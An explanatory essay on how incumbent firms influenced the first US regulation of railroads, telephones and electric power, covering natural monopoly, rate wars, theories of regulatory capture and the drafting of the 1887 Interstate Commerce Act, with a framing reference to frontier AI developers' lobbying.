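# How Incumbents Shaped the First Regulation of Railroads, Telephones and Electricity, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

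## The three industries and the rules they received

Between 1887 and 1935 the United States wrote its first lasting rules for railroads, telephones and electric power. By 1935 state and federal commissions oversaw prices, and often mergers and new construction, in all three industries. Some incumbents, the firms that already dominated each industry, fought the new rules, while others bargained over them or asked for regulation. Historians and economists still disagree about whether the rules checked these firms or protected them. The dispute matters again because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now making their own proposals to lawmakers.

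### Why one seller was often cheaper than two

A railroad has to buy land, grade it and lay track before it can carry any freight. Economists call these fixed costs because they hardly change with the amount of traffic. Spending on fuel, crews and loading rises with each shipment. In *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, Kanazawa and Noll (1994) write a railroad's yearly cost as F + mq, where F is the fixed cost, q the number of shipments and m the cost of one more shipment.

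Suppose, for illustration, that a railroad line costs $100,000 a year to own and maintain, plus $1 for every ton it carries. At 50,000 tons a year the total is $150,000, or $3 a ton. The average falls to $2 at 100,000 tons and $1.50 at 200,000. If a second company builds an identical line through the same valley and the two split 100,000 tons of freight evenly, each carries 50,000 tons at $3 a ton. Moving the valley's freight then costs $300,000 a year, when one line could do it for $200,000.

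A market of this kind is a natural monopoly. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, defines this as a market in which one firm can produce the whole output for less than any two or more firms could. This can hold even when average cost is rising. In Joskow's example, a firm's total cost of producing q units is 1 + q². Its average cost is lowest at one unit and rises from there, yet a single firm stays cheaper than two until output reaches about 1.41 units, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost again. At two units, one firm would spend 5, while two firms would spend 4 in total. A market can therefore stop being a natural monopoly as it grows, and Kanazawa and Noll expect this of railroads once traffic congests a line.

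The same arithmetic explains why competition between two lines led to rate wars. Once the track is laid, its owners must pay for it whether or not the trains run full, so in the example any rate above $1 a ton is better than an empty car. Each line therefore has a reason to undercut the other until the rate is near $1, where neither recovers the cost of its track. These wars usually ended in bankruptcy, a merger or a pool, in which rival railroads agreed to share traffic or revenue so that none gained by cutting rates.

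Electric companies had costly plants and wires and needed to use the public streets. Geddes, an economist writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says this need tied them closely to state and local governments from the industry's founding in 1879. The best figures on rival networks in the same street come from manufactured gas, which faced the same problem and which cities and states usually regulated alongside electricity. Troesken (2006), in *Regime Change and Corruption*, describes large cities with six or seven competing utility companies. On Chicago's west side in the late 1880s, rival gas companies drove the price of a thousand cubic feet from $2.25 to $1.00. Within a few years the city's gas companies had merged into one, and rates rose by 25 percent. Atlanta, Baltimore, Buffalo, Cleveland and New York went through the same cycle.

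The last step towards monopoly in Chicago's gas industry owed something to legislation as well as to cost. Troesken's earlier study of the Chicago companies, *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (1994), reports that six new companies entered the market between 1881 and 1885, after a new way of making gas had cut the cost of a plant. The established producers formed a trust, but more rivals entered. Entry stopped after 1897, when the Illinois legislature, partly in response to the producers' lobbying, restricted new companies and removed legal obstacles to merger.

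The cost explanation fits telephones poorly. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) shows that utility economists of the 1920s and 1930s believed the average cost of serving a subscriber rose as a telephone exchange, the office that connects subscribers' lines, grew. The switching equipment of the day had to allow for a connection between every pair of subscribers. N subscribers form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so an exchange that grew from 100 to 200 subscribers went from 4,950 pairs to 19,900.

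A single telephone network had an advantage because a telephone is worth more to its owner when it reaches more people. If two companies refuse to link their wires, a shopkeeper with customers on both systems has to rent two telephones and pay two bills. Mueller stresses that a single network saves the customer money but does not lower the company's costs, so this argument differs from the one about railroad track. The problem could also be solved without a monopoly, since two companies can in principle link their networks and go on competing.

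Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, calls the idea that telephones were a natural monopoly a "comforting mythology". Pai, then a member of the federal commission that regulates telephones, noted that the patents of the Bell System, AT&T's network, began to expire in 1893. Bell's market share then fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907, while the number of telephones grew from 270,000 to about six million. These figures are strong evidence that rivals could enter and survive. They are weaker evidence on whether subscribers were better off with two unconnected systems in one town, the usual form of competition.

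### The prices that made enemies

Farmers, merchants and city politicians did not take up regulation because of cost curves. They objected to particular prices.

The most famous grievance was over the price of short hauls compared with long ones. Long hauls ran between major centers, such as Chicago and an Atlantic port. Short hauls ran from a country depot to the nearest center, often over part of the same track. Several railroads competed for the long hauls, as did barges on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi when the water was open, but most farm towns had one railroad and no river. Kanazawa and Noll report that most rural shippers paid more for short hauls than shippers paid for long hauls on competitive routes. A farmer might pay $3 a ton to send grain 100 miles while a merchant farther up the line paid $2 a ton to send the same kind of grain 300 miles, on a train that passed through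 the farmer's town.

Railroads had a reason to price this way, because a high rate on the long route sent freight to a rival, while the only limit on rates in the town was the cost of hauling grain by wagon to another railroad or a navigable river. The town's residents had often helped pay for the line, because communities competed for a place on the route by offering subsidies.

The second complaint was about rebates. A railroad would charge everyone the same rate, then refund part of it to a favored customer, usually a large one. The National Archives notes in *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* that small farmers lacked the volume to get such terms. Because the rebates were often secret, a merchant who paid the full rate could lose business to a competitor without learning why.

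In cities, each new rival company dug up the streets again to lay its own pipes or wires. The price wars that followed tended to end in mergers and higher bills.

Governments had tried to limit prices by writing maximums into companies' charters and operating agreements. States put ceilings into railroad charters in the 1850s, but the cost of shipping fell so far in the 1860s that the ceilings no longer restrained railroads even in towns where they had a monopoly. Cleveland's 1867 agreement with a gas company set a limit of $3 per thousand cubic feet, but by the early 1870s the company was charging $2. Limits fixed for decades could not keep up with changing technology, which is one reason lawmakers moved towards permanent regulators who could adjust them.

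### The tools

The oldest tool is common carriage, the duty of a firm to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Joskow traces it to the "common callings" of English law, trades whose members had to provide adequate service at reasonable prices to anyone who wanted it. Congress built the *Interstate Commerce Act* of 1887 on this duty. The act required every railroad charge to be "reasonable and just", outlawed rebates, and made railroads post their rates in every depot, in large type, with ten days' notice of any increase. Its short-haul rule barred railroads from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, under substantially similar conditions. The new commission could grant exceptions.

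Rate regulation goes further because a public body decides what the price may be. A legislature can write a ceiling into law, or a commission can use rate-of-return regulation, under which prices cover a firm's costs and an approved return on its investment. Suppose the owners of the railroad line in the earlier example invested $1 million and a commission allows them a 6 percent return, or $60,000 a year. Add $40,000 for upkeep and $100,000 to carry 100,000 tons, and the approved rate is $2 a ton. State and federal utility commissions still rely mainly on this method, according to *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024), and they also review whether each investment was prudent. The method also protects profit. From 1898 the Supreme Court required regulators to let firms earn a competitive return on reasonable investment, which gave owners a legal price floor.

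A franchise is a city's permission to use its streets. It was a contract, so the company had to agree to its terms, and it typically lasted twenty to fifty years. In an exclusive franchise, the city promised not to give anyone else the same permission in that territory. But courts in Connecticut, Kansas and Kentucky ruled that local governments had no power to grant perpetual and exclusive franchises.

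States also controlled entry by requiring a firm to obtain a certificate of convenience and necessity before it could enter a market or build a line. Fleming explains in the *Business History Review* that a newcomer had to convince regulators it would meet a public demand that existing firms did not. Supporters wanted to prevent the wasteful duplication and ruinous price wars described above, but the Cato Institute argues in *CON Job* that these laws existed to restrict competition and raise the prices of established companies.

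An early survey of the laws, *Certificates of Convenience and Necessity* (Hall, 1929), gives the critics some support. It found that nearly every state required such certificates for utilities by 1929, and that the growth of bus lines had greatly sped up their spread. A bus company needs little capital, so the argument that high fixed costs justify limiting entry barely applies to it. The reasons Hall gave for the laws included congested highways and irresponsible carriers, but also the threat that cheap entry posed to "long established and important operators".

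Interconnection means linking two firms' networks so that customers of one can reach customers of the other. The 1887 act required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but it did not require them to let rivals use their track. Interconnection mattered more for telephones. Strict terms can cripple a newcomer by leaving its subscribers unable to call most of the town, and Mueller warns that very generous terms can undermine the incumbent by letting newcomers take only the profitable routes.

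The United States came to favor applying these rules through independent commissions, permanent boards with their own engineers, accountants and lawyers. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887, set the pattern. It had five members with staggered terms. No more than three could come from one party, and none could own railroad stock or bonds. The commissioners could demand a railroad's books and question its officers, but they could not enforce their own orders and had to sue in federal court when a railroad refused to comply. The University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* attributes this weakness to the act's reliance on a judicial process.

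Regulation also depended on which level of government held these powers. Cities controlled their streets, but a federal court ruled in 1904 that Chicago could not set gas prices without authority from the state. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's price limits on grain warehouses and allowed states to regulate businesses "clothed with a public interest." But in *Wabash* (1886), it ruled that states could not regulate any part of an interstate railroad shipment, which left the long-haul and short-haul problem to Congress.

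### The rules in order

| Date | Rule | Level | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873–74 | Railroad laws of Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin | State | Capped fares and freight rates and limited price discrimination |
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | Federal | Banned rebates and pooling, set the short-haul rule and created the Interstate Commerce Commission |
| 1907 | Utility commissions in Wisconsin and New York | State | Brought gas and electric companies under state regulators |
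| 1913 | Kingsbury Commitment | Federal settlement | AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, limit its purchases of rival telephone companies and connect them to its long-distance lines |
| 1920 | Transportation Act | Federal | Gave the commission power over minimum railroad rates and the building of new lines |
| 1921 | Willis-Graham Act | Federal | Let the commission approve mergers between competing telephone companies |
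| 1934 | Communications Act | Federal | Moved interstate telephone regulation to a new Federal Communications Commission |
| 1935 | Public Utility Holding Company Act | Federal | Restricted the parent companies that controlled groups of electric and gas utilities |

The table lists the laws of the 1870s first, as forerunners. By the end of that decade, three of the four states had repealed or gutted theirs, and only the Illinois law lasted.

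It is hard to tell from such a list whom each rule helped. In the earlier example, the farmer pays $3 for the short trip and the merchant pays $2 for the long one. After 1887 a railroad could obey the short-haul rule by cutting the farmer's rate to $2 or by raising the merchant's to $3. If its rivals also raised their rates, the law would have ended a price war that the railroads had failed to end themselves. The wording of the act allows both outcomes, so the only way to tell which one happened is to look at the rates railroads went on to charge.

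A firm's public support for a law is just as ambiguous. Troesken's evidence from Chicago fits the view that gas companies lobbied for a state commission because they feared the city council more. Such a company might well have preferred no regulation at all, so its support for the commission is weak evidence that it expected to control the commission.

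## What theories of regulation predict about incumbents

Economists have four main explanations of why governments regulate industries: to protect the public from monopoly, to serve the industries themselves, to win political support from both firms and customers, and to carry out a long-term bargain between a company and the people it serves. They make different predictions about who lobbied for the laws of 1887 to 1935 and who gained from them.

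### The public-interest view

On the public-interest view, governments step in where markets work badly. *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* (Mahoney, 2025) lists monopoly, costs that fall on outsiders, and buyers who know less than sellers as examples. The usual reason for regulating railroads and utilities was natural monopoly. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) summarizes the argument that government should keep other firms out of such a market and then control the price, because a firm without rivals will sell less and charge more.

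The railroad line in the earlier example costs $100,000 a year plus $1 a ton. Suppose its customers would ship 200,000 tons a year at a rate of $1 a ton, and 25,000 fewer tons for every dollar added to the rate. An unregulated monopolist would earn the most by charging $5 a ton, carrying 100,000 tons for a profit of $300,000. A commission that cared only about shippers would set the rate at about $1.54, the lowest that covers the line's costs, and the railroad would carry about 87,000 more tons than the monopolist would.

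This is a good reason to want regulation, but it does not explain why officials would supply it. Mahoney points out that a regulator's pay hardly depends on how well the public does, so the theory works only if officials are unusually public-spirited. Natural monopoly alone also cannot explain the timing. The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1993 that utility commissions appeared at almost the same time in states with very different economies.

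### Regulation that industries acquire

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, or official prices that stop its members from undercutting one another.

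Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. American oil import quotas cost buyers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners preferred quotas because newcomers would have claimed a share of any cash. By the same reasoning, an incumbent electric company would be expected to ask for a certificate of convenience and necessity, which limits entry, before it asks for money.

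Voters tolerate this because each loses little. Five billion dollars a year came to about $25 for each American, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, while the refiners stood to gain enough to pay for lobbyists and campaigns. Stigler argued that if a legislator refuses favors to ten large industries, all ten will back an opponent at the next election.

Under the theory, the largest firm does not necessarily get everything it wants, because small firms also have votes and allies. In the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Firms also spend time and money on legal procedure.

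Stigler's best evidence came from railroads, which wanted to limit competition from trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads' average haul was longer (so trucks threatened them less), and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is fair evidence that railroads used state law against a rival industry, but it does not show that they obtained the laws governing their own rates.

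A second test, on when states began to license barbers, doctors and other occupations, gave weaker results, and Stigler conceded that they were not robust. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the magazine of a Chicago research center named after Stigler, says his famous line about industries acquiring regulation is overstated. Mahoney notes that the theory also never explains why an industry seeks regulation in one decade and not another.

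### Peltzman's balancing regulator

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, kept the idea that politicians trade in regulation but let customers bid for it too. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) models a regulator who maximizes political support, M(p, π), where p is the price customers pay and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and rises with profit. The regulator cannot choose the two separately, because profit depends on the price: π = π(p). Profit rises with the price up to the monopoly price, then falls because too many customers leave.

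A small price increase affects support in two ways. It angers customers, which changes support by ∂M/∂p, a negative number. It also adds profit at the rate π′(p), and each extra dollar of profit changes support by ∂M/∂π, a positive number. At the price the regulator chooses, the two effects cancel:

∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × π′(p) = 0

Solving for the slope of the profit curve gives:

π′(p) = −(∂M/∂p) ÷ (∂M/∂π)

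The right-hand side is positive, so profit must still be rising with price at the regulator's price. At the monopoly price π′(p) is zero, so the regulator's price must be lower. Intuitively, a small cut from the monopoly price barely reduces the firm's profit and pleases every customer, so a politician will always make it.

To see where the price settles in the railroad example, suppose a regulator starts with 500 points of support, gains one point for every $1,000 of railroad profit and loses 100 points for every dollar of the rate.

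| Rate per ton | Tons shipped | Railroad's profit | Regulator's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 200,000 | −$100,000 | 300 |
| $1.54 | 187,000 | about $0 | 346 |
| $3.00 | 150,000 | $200,000 | 400 |
| $5.00 | 100,000 | $300,000 | 300 |

Support peaks at $3, above the cost of service and below the monopoly price. Whether the railroads gain from this rate depends on what they charged before. A monopolist that had charged $5 loses $100,000 a year. If a rate war had driven the rate to $1, raising it to $3 brings in an extra $2 on each of 150,000 tons, or $300,000 a year in total, whether one railroad carries the freight or two share it. Regulation therefore helps firms most where competition had been fierce and customers most where a monopoly had set the price. If the price is already near $3, a regulator has little support to gain by stepping in.

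In the 1880s, railroads competed for long hauls but had a monopoly on most short ones. Applied to each route separately, the model predicts that regulation would raise long-haul rates and lower short-haul rates.

The model's weakness is that nobody can observe the support function. Some version of that function will fit almost any price between cost and the monopoly price, so the model's useful predictions are about whether prices rise or fall.

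Peltzman later took a less absolute view than Stigler, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can protect the public and still reduce competition. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The 2010 US banking reforms were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many small banks to leave the market.

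### Regulation as a long-term contract

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz questioned whether natural monopoly required regulation. He argued that a city could auction the right to serve it to the company that promised the lowest price, so that competition among bidders would replace competition among networks. Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, and Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, defended regulation. They argued that an auction would not solve the harder problems, which arise after the company has built its network.

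Pipes, wires and track last for decades and are worth little anywhere else. Once a company has laid them, a government can cut the price almost to running cost and the company will still operate. If a legislature set the railroad's rate at $1.10, the line would lose about $80,000 a year, but it would lose $100,000 by shutting down. Investors who foresee this will refuse to build or will demand a high return for the risk. The company also has power over the city, because it can let service decline when nobody can replace the company quickly.

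Both sides therefore want a long contract, but nobody can write one that anticipates thirty years of changes in cost and technology. Someone has to audit the company, adjust the price and settle disputes, so the arrangement looks much like regulation by a commission. Williamson's example was Oakland, California, which in 1970 invited bids to build a cable television system and promised the contract to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. Disputes over price, quality and delays followed, and the city could not or would not use its right to replace the company.

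Later studies of cable television reported better results from auctions. The economist Robin Prager examined 92 Massachusetts communities and judged their experience "quite favorable." Crocker and Masten object that these studies do not compare the contracts with how regulation would have handled the same service.

Priest found a similar history among utilities in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Cities first responded to problems with their franchises by writing more detailed contracts. When that failed, they let council committees or arbitrators adjust the terms. On this account, the state commissions of the early 1900s were another step in a long-standing relationship between utilities and government.

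Sidak and Spulber (1996), in *Deregulatory Takings*, describe the regulatory bargain as control over entry, regulated rates and an obligation to serve. On this view, the entry limits that Stigler saw as a favor to incumbents may be what makes investors willing to build. The two theories are hard to tell apart because both predict that companies will support commissions and that the law will keep rivals out. They differ over whether customers also gain.

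### Capture at the start and capture later

A law may favor the public when a legislature passes it but favor the industry a generation later. In statutory capture, firms shape the law in their favor while lawmakers are writing it. In agency capture, the officials who carry out the law come to serve the firms. Stigler's theory covers both, although his 1971 article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture," as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

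In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), an influential account of agency capture, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission needed political allies to protect its budget and powers. Farmers and merchants filled that role until the First World War. By then the commission had ended the worst price discrimination, so these shippers lost interest, and the railroads had decided to accept regulation. The Transportation Act of 1920 required the commission to set rates that would give the industry a fair return, and the commission came to rely on railroad managers for support.

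Huntington's evidence includes railroad officials' lavish praise for the commission. Praise alone is weak evidence, since a company may also praise a judge who treats it fairly. The change in the commission's allies is stronger evidence. If Huntington was right, we can infer little about who won in 1887 from the commission's friendliness to railroads in the 1920s.

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, generalized this pattern in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), describing a life cycle in which commissions pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A young commission fights the industry, but public attention fades, and the mature commission adopts the industry's outlook. In old age it mostly protects existing arrangements. The evidence for this life cycle was limited, and Bernstein later complained in *The Regulatory Process* that scholars had rarely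 studied how regulation affected either firms or consumers. The economist Barry Weingast doubted that decline was inevitable, arguing in a doctoral thesis (1978) that a captured agency could recover once ordinary voters began to care about its work again.

### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a researcher must first define the public interest in terms that evidence could contradict, then show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest. The researcher must also show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

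The Illinois law of 1897 that restricted new gas companies shows how demanding this is. The established producers lobbied for it and entry stopped, which is good evidence of intent and action. Whether the law hurt the public depends on whether one company could serve Chicago more cheaply than several, and what it then charged. A rise in the companies' share prices would not prove harm, because a bargain that made investment safer would also raise them.

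Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefits of a rule that still does more good than harm. Evidence that incumbents gained from a law is therefore not enough to show that the public lost.

In the same book, the legal historian William Novak argued that the capture thesis misreads the Progressive Era, the decades of reform around 1900. Reformers already knew that railroads and utilities bought influence in legislatures and city councils, and they created independent commissions partly to break it. This challenges the historian Gabriel Kolko's view that the railroads themselves wanted federal regulation. The 1887 ban on commissioners owning railroad stock fits Novak's reading. But the reformers' awareness of this danger does not prove that their safeguards worked,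 and companies could support a commission for their own reasons.

### The predictions compared

Several theories predict that regulation will limit entry and that companies will support it, so the order in which states acted is a better test of them. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* describes two explanations for the electricity commissions. If companies wanted commissions in order to escape low prices, states with low rates should have acted first. If commissions protected investment from corrupt city governments, the first to act should have been the states where franchises were least secure.

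| | Public interest | Regulation acquired by industry | Peltzman's balancing | Long-term contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lobbies | Customers and reformers, against the incumbents | Incumbents, with little organized opposition | Firms in competitive markets and customers of monopolies | Companies with large fixed investments, and customers who want reliable service |
| Which clauses appear | Price ceilings, bans on discrimination, a duty to serve | Entry limits, minimum prices, curbs on substitutes | A mixture of favors to firms and to groups of customers | Entry limits in exchange for controlled prices and a duty to serve |
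| Whose shares rise | Those of businesses that buy the service, while monopolists' shares fall | Incumbents' | Those of firms that had faced fierce competition, while monopolists' shares fall | Those of incumbents whose investments become safer |
| Which states act first | Those with the highest monopoly prices | Those where competition has kept prices and profits low | Those with prices far above or far below the political balance | Those where local politics most threatens investment |
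| What happens to prices and entry | Prices fall, and entry closes only where one firm is cheaper | Prices rise and entry falls | Low competitive prices rise, high monopoly prices fall, and entry falls where it would undercut the chosen price | Prices cover investment and may rise, entry falls and investment grows |

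## Railroads: letters, lobbying and legal texts, 1877 to 1935

Historians of the railroad laws work mainly from letters, testimony, draft bills and congressional debates. These records can show who asked for a law, which clauses each side wanted and sometimes who wrote them. Historians need other evidence, such as freight rates, to show what a law did. They also have to judge how typical a quoted executive was, because railroads differed in size, location and debt. As with the Chicago gas companies, an executive's support for one bill may reflect fear of a harsher one.

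### Kolko's case that railroads wanted regulation

Gabriel Kolko argued in a 1965 book that the railroads were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" between 1877 and 1916, contrary to the usual account, in which farmers and merchants imposed regulation on railroads that fought it bitterly. Harbeson (1967), a reply that reuses the book's title, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, summarizes Kolko's argument that railroads welcomed federal regulation because they wanted stable rates and profits and could not secure them by agreement among themselves. In Kolko's account, they also expected a federal regulator to be easier to influence than the states, whose laws they thought punitive.

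Every agreement was vulnerable to cheating. Suppose the two valley railroads in the earlier example agree to charge $3 a ton and carry 50,000 tons each, which just covers their costs. One of them then secretly offers some of the other's customers a refund of 50 cents a ton and wins 20,000 tons. It collects $2.50 on each of those tons, spends $1 carrying it and gains $30,000 a year. Its partner loses $40,000 and will probably start offering refunds too. A pool removed the temptation by making the line that carried too much pay the line that carried too little. But most American courts refused to enforce such agreements, so a line that broke its promise could keep the money.

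Heavy railroad building in the early 1880s added to the strain. The New York Central began cutting rates, and by 1886 the rate war had driven them down 20 percent, according to *With Iron Interlaced*, Strub's student history of the early railroad laws. By then, many railroad leaders had concluded that regulation was inevitable and that they should shape it themselves.

Kolko and later writers found statements that fit this argument. One contemporary account, reproduced in economist Murray Rothbard's *The Progressive Era* (Mises Institute), reported that most railroad managers thought the only practical remedy was a confederation of railroads "under governmental sanction and control." In 1885 Albert Fink, who ran the leading railroad pool, asked Congress to make pooling agreements enforceable in court.

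The most famous document is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became United States attorney general the next year, to Charles Perkins, the president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. Perkins wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, and Olney advised against it. He reasoned that the commission satisfied the public even though the courts had left its supervision almost nominal, and that commissioners would lean towards the railroads' view as the agency aged. The commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people," in the words Huntington quotes.

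Olney's letter to Perkins is strong evidence that a clever railroad lawyer saw how to use a weak commission, but it offers little evidence about who wanted the commission created. Olney wrote it five years after Congress had set up the commission, and Perkins still wanted it abolished. According to Huntington, Olney was ahead of the industry, which accepted regulation only around the time of the First World War.

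### The historians who disagreed

Lee Benson had argued in 1955 that the merchants of New York City did more than anyone else to bring about federal regulation. They believed that railroad pricing favored rival cities, and they persuaded the state legislature to investigate the railroads in 1879. The inquiry found rate discrimination, favors to giant companies and inflated issues of stock. Benson found that railroad leaders came to support regulation somewhat reluctantly. On this account, the business interests that produced the law were the railroads' customers.

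Edward Purcell, writing in 1967, put more weight on the independent oil producers of Pennsylvania, whose competitor Standard Oil received railroad rebates. In 1876, at their request, a Pittsburgh congressman had introduced a bill to outlaw rebates, and Purcell held that their campaign led directly to a broader House bill in 1878. He concluded that many kinds of businessmen, rather than a single class, were behind the eventual act. In his account, they felt threatened by the new national economy, and each group wanted federal protection from other parties.

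Kolko argued that because shippers were divided, the railroads could always find some group willing to speak for them, and so could get the laws they favored. He conceded that the railroads had not deliberately started the movement for regulation, and that no law could have passed without shippers' support. This leaves the narrower claim that railroads steered a movement others had begun. Harbeson rejected even this and defended the older view that the laws served the public.

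Other critics objected to Kolko's handling of documents. *The Political Capitalism of Gabriel Kolko* (Burt, 2015) describes the objections of two free-market writers, Robert Bradley and Roger Donway. They point out that Fink wanted the courts to enforce pools that railroads had joined voluntarily, and that he warned Congress against imposing them. This distinction matters for whether railroads wanted a regulator, but much less to a shipper, who would pay the pool's rates in either case.

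Bradley and Donway also say that Kolko misread a statement by the railroad builder James J. Hill as a defense of trusts, when Hill was explaining why the public disliked them. They advise historians to be "extremely wary of quoting Kolko" (reprinted in Econlib, 2015). They had no obvious motive to discredit Kolko's attack on regulation, since libertarians had welcomed it and Bradley had at first accepted it on Rothbard's advice. The railroad historian Maury Klein went further, judging that critics had "pretty thoroughly demolished" Kolko's version of capture.

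Kolko's suggestion that railroads wanted federal law to protect them from the states also fits the 1887 act badly. In 1886, the Supreme Court's *Wabash* ruling had already stopped states from regulating interstate shipments. The act did not cover the rates that states could still control, because its first section excluded shipments wholly within one state. Until 1914, the Supreme Court did not let the commission override state rates that discriminated against interstate traffic.

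### The Reagan and Cullom bills

The act grew out of more than 150 bills introduced over nearly twenty years, according to the reference article *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Most of its wording came from two of them, one sponsored by Representative John Reagan of Texas and the other by Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois. Reagan wanted flat prohibitions that shippers could enforce in court. Cullom's Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce recommended a national commission in January 1886 and described publicity as the best remedy for unjust discrimination.

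The Senate passed Cullom's bill in May 1886 and the House passed Reagan's in July. A committee from both chambers then merged them. The trade journal *Railway Age* reprinted both bills beside the final act in *Light on the Law* (1887), a handbook for puzzled readers.

| | Reagan's bill (House) | Cullom's bill (Senate) | The act of 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Private lawsuits and fines of up to $2,000 | A five-member commission, court orders and fines of up to $5,000 | A commission, or a private lawsuit if the shipper preferred, and fines of up to $5,000 |
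| Short hauls | No higher charge for a shorter trip within a longer one on the same railroad | The same ban, but only under similar conditions and where the trips shared a starting point or destination; the commission could grant exceptions | Covered any shorter trip within a longer one, but only under similar conditions; the commission could grant exceptions after investigating |
| Pooling | Banned | The commission would study it and report to Congress | Banned |
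| Publishing rates | Posted in every depot, with five days' notice of increases | Filed with the commission, which would decide how widely to publish them; ten days' notice of increases | Posted in every depot and filed with the commission; ten days' notice of increases |
| Passengers | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

On a line with stations A, B, C and D, in that order, the short-haul rule in Cullom's bill would have let a railroad charge more for B to C than for A to D, because the two trips share neither end. The act closed that gap but kept Cullom's condition that the two trips take place "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions." Reagan's bill had no such condition, and the phrase gave railroads a defense that eventually succeeded in court.

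### Which clauses the railroads wanted

Section 1 required charges to be reasonable and just. The common law already placed that duty on railroads, so the section's effect depended on who would apply it.

Section 2 outlawed rebates, a ban that both bills contained. The railroads' interests were mixed. A single line could gain freight by offering a rebate, but all of them lost revenue when a big customer played one against another.

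Section 3 forbade undue favors to any person, place or type of traffic and required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines. It did not require them to share their tracks or terminals. This exception came from the Senate bill and suited companies that already owned well-placed city terminals.

Railroads opposed the short-haul rule in section 4, and many began asking for exemptions as soon as the commission met. They objected at least as much to section 5, which banned pooling. Senator Orville Platt of Connecticut refused to sign the merged bill because of that clause. He told the Senate that pools handled all the interstate freight in the country, and that breaking them up within sixty days would start a general rate war.

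Section 6, on publishing rates, was more attractive to the railroads. Cullom defended it as a way of giving them the stable rates they had asked for and pooling had failed to deliver. A line that published its rates could not legally cut them in secret, so its rivals could see what it charged. But the section required advance notice only of increases. A railroad could lower its published rate at once if it posted the new rate immediately, so a rate war could go on in the open.

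Section 7 barred railroads from splitting an interstate shipment into shorter trips to escape the act, and sections 8 to 10 dealt with damages and fines. Section 11 created the commission, which railroad leaders preferred to Reagan's plan. A commission could weigh their reasons for a rate and grant exceptions, while Reagan's bill would have exposed them to shippers' lawsuits under rigid prohibitions.

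Senators disagreed about how willing the railroads were to be regulated. Cullom said they had "finally become reconciled to some national legislation," because they could not protect themselves from one another. Six days later, James Wilson of Iowa told the Senate that railroad managers had resolutely opposed every state or federal effort at reform. Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Cullom needed the votes of senators who thought the bill too harsh, and Wilson spoke for a state where farmers resented the railroads. Leland Stanford of California, who had made a fortune in railroads, opposed the principle of the bill.

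Shippers were not united either, and the Minneapolis Board of Trade sent Congress a protest just before the final votes. The historian Albro Martin called the resulting law "pure compromise in the worst American tradition." The railroads got published rates, a loophole in the short-haul rule, and a commission instead of the enforcement by lawsuit that Reagan had proposed. But they lost the right to pool, which Fink had asked Congress to strengthen. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that the railroads controlled the drafting, and it fits better with Peltzman's theory that lawmakers give something to each side.

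### Ten years of defeats in court

President Cleveland appointed the five commissioners, who elected Thomas Cooley, a respected former judge from Michigan, chairman. Cooley had arbitrated disputes among the big eastern railroads and had just been running part of the bankrupt Wabash line for its creditors. The commission's first official order suspended the short-haul rule for the members of a southern railroad association, and in late April 1887 it did the same for the transcontinental lines. It also rejected several other petitions and scolded the railroads that sent them.

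In June 1887 the commission went further in a case involving the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, letting railroads decide initially whether conditions on two routes were similar enough for the short-haul rule to apply. Kolko saw this as a favor to the railroads. Harbeson replies that Henry Friendly, a distinguished federal judge, later praised Cooley's opinion as a model for administrators. The ruling is weak evidence of capture, because an agency with five members and thousands of routes to review may have had little choice.

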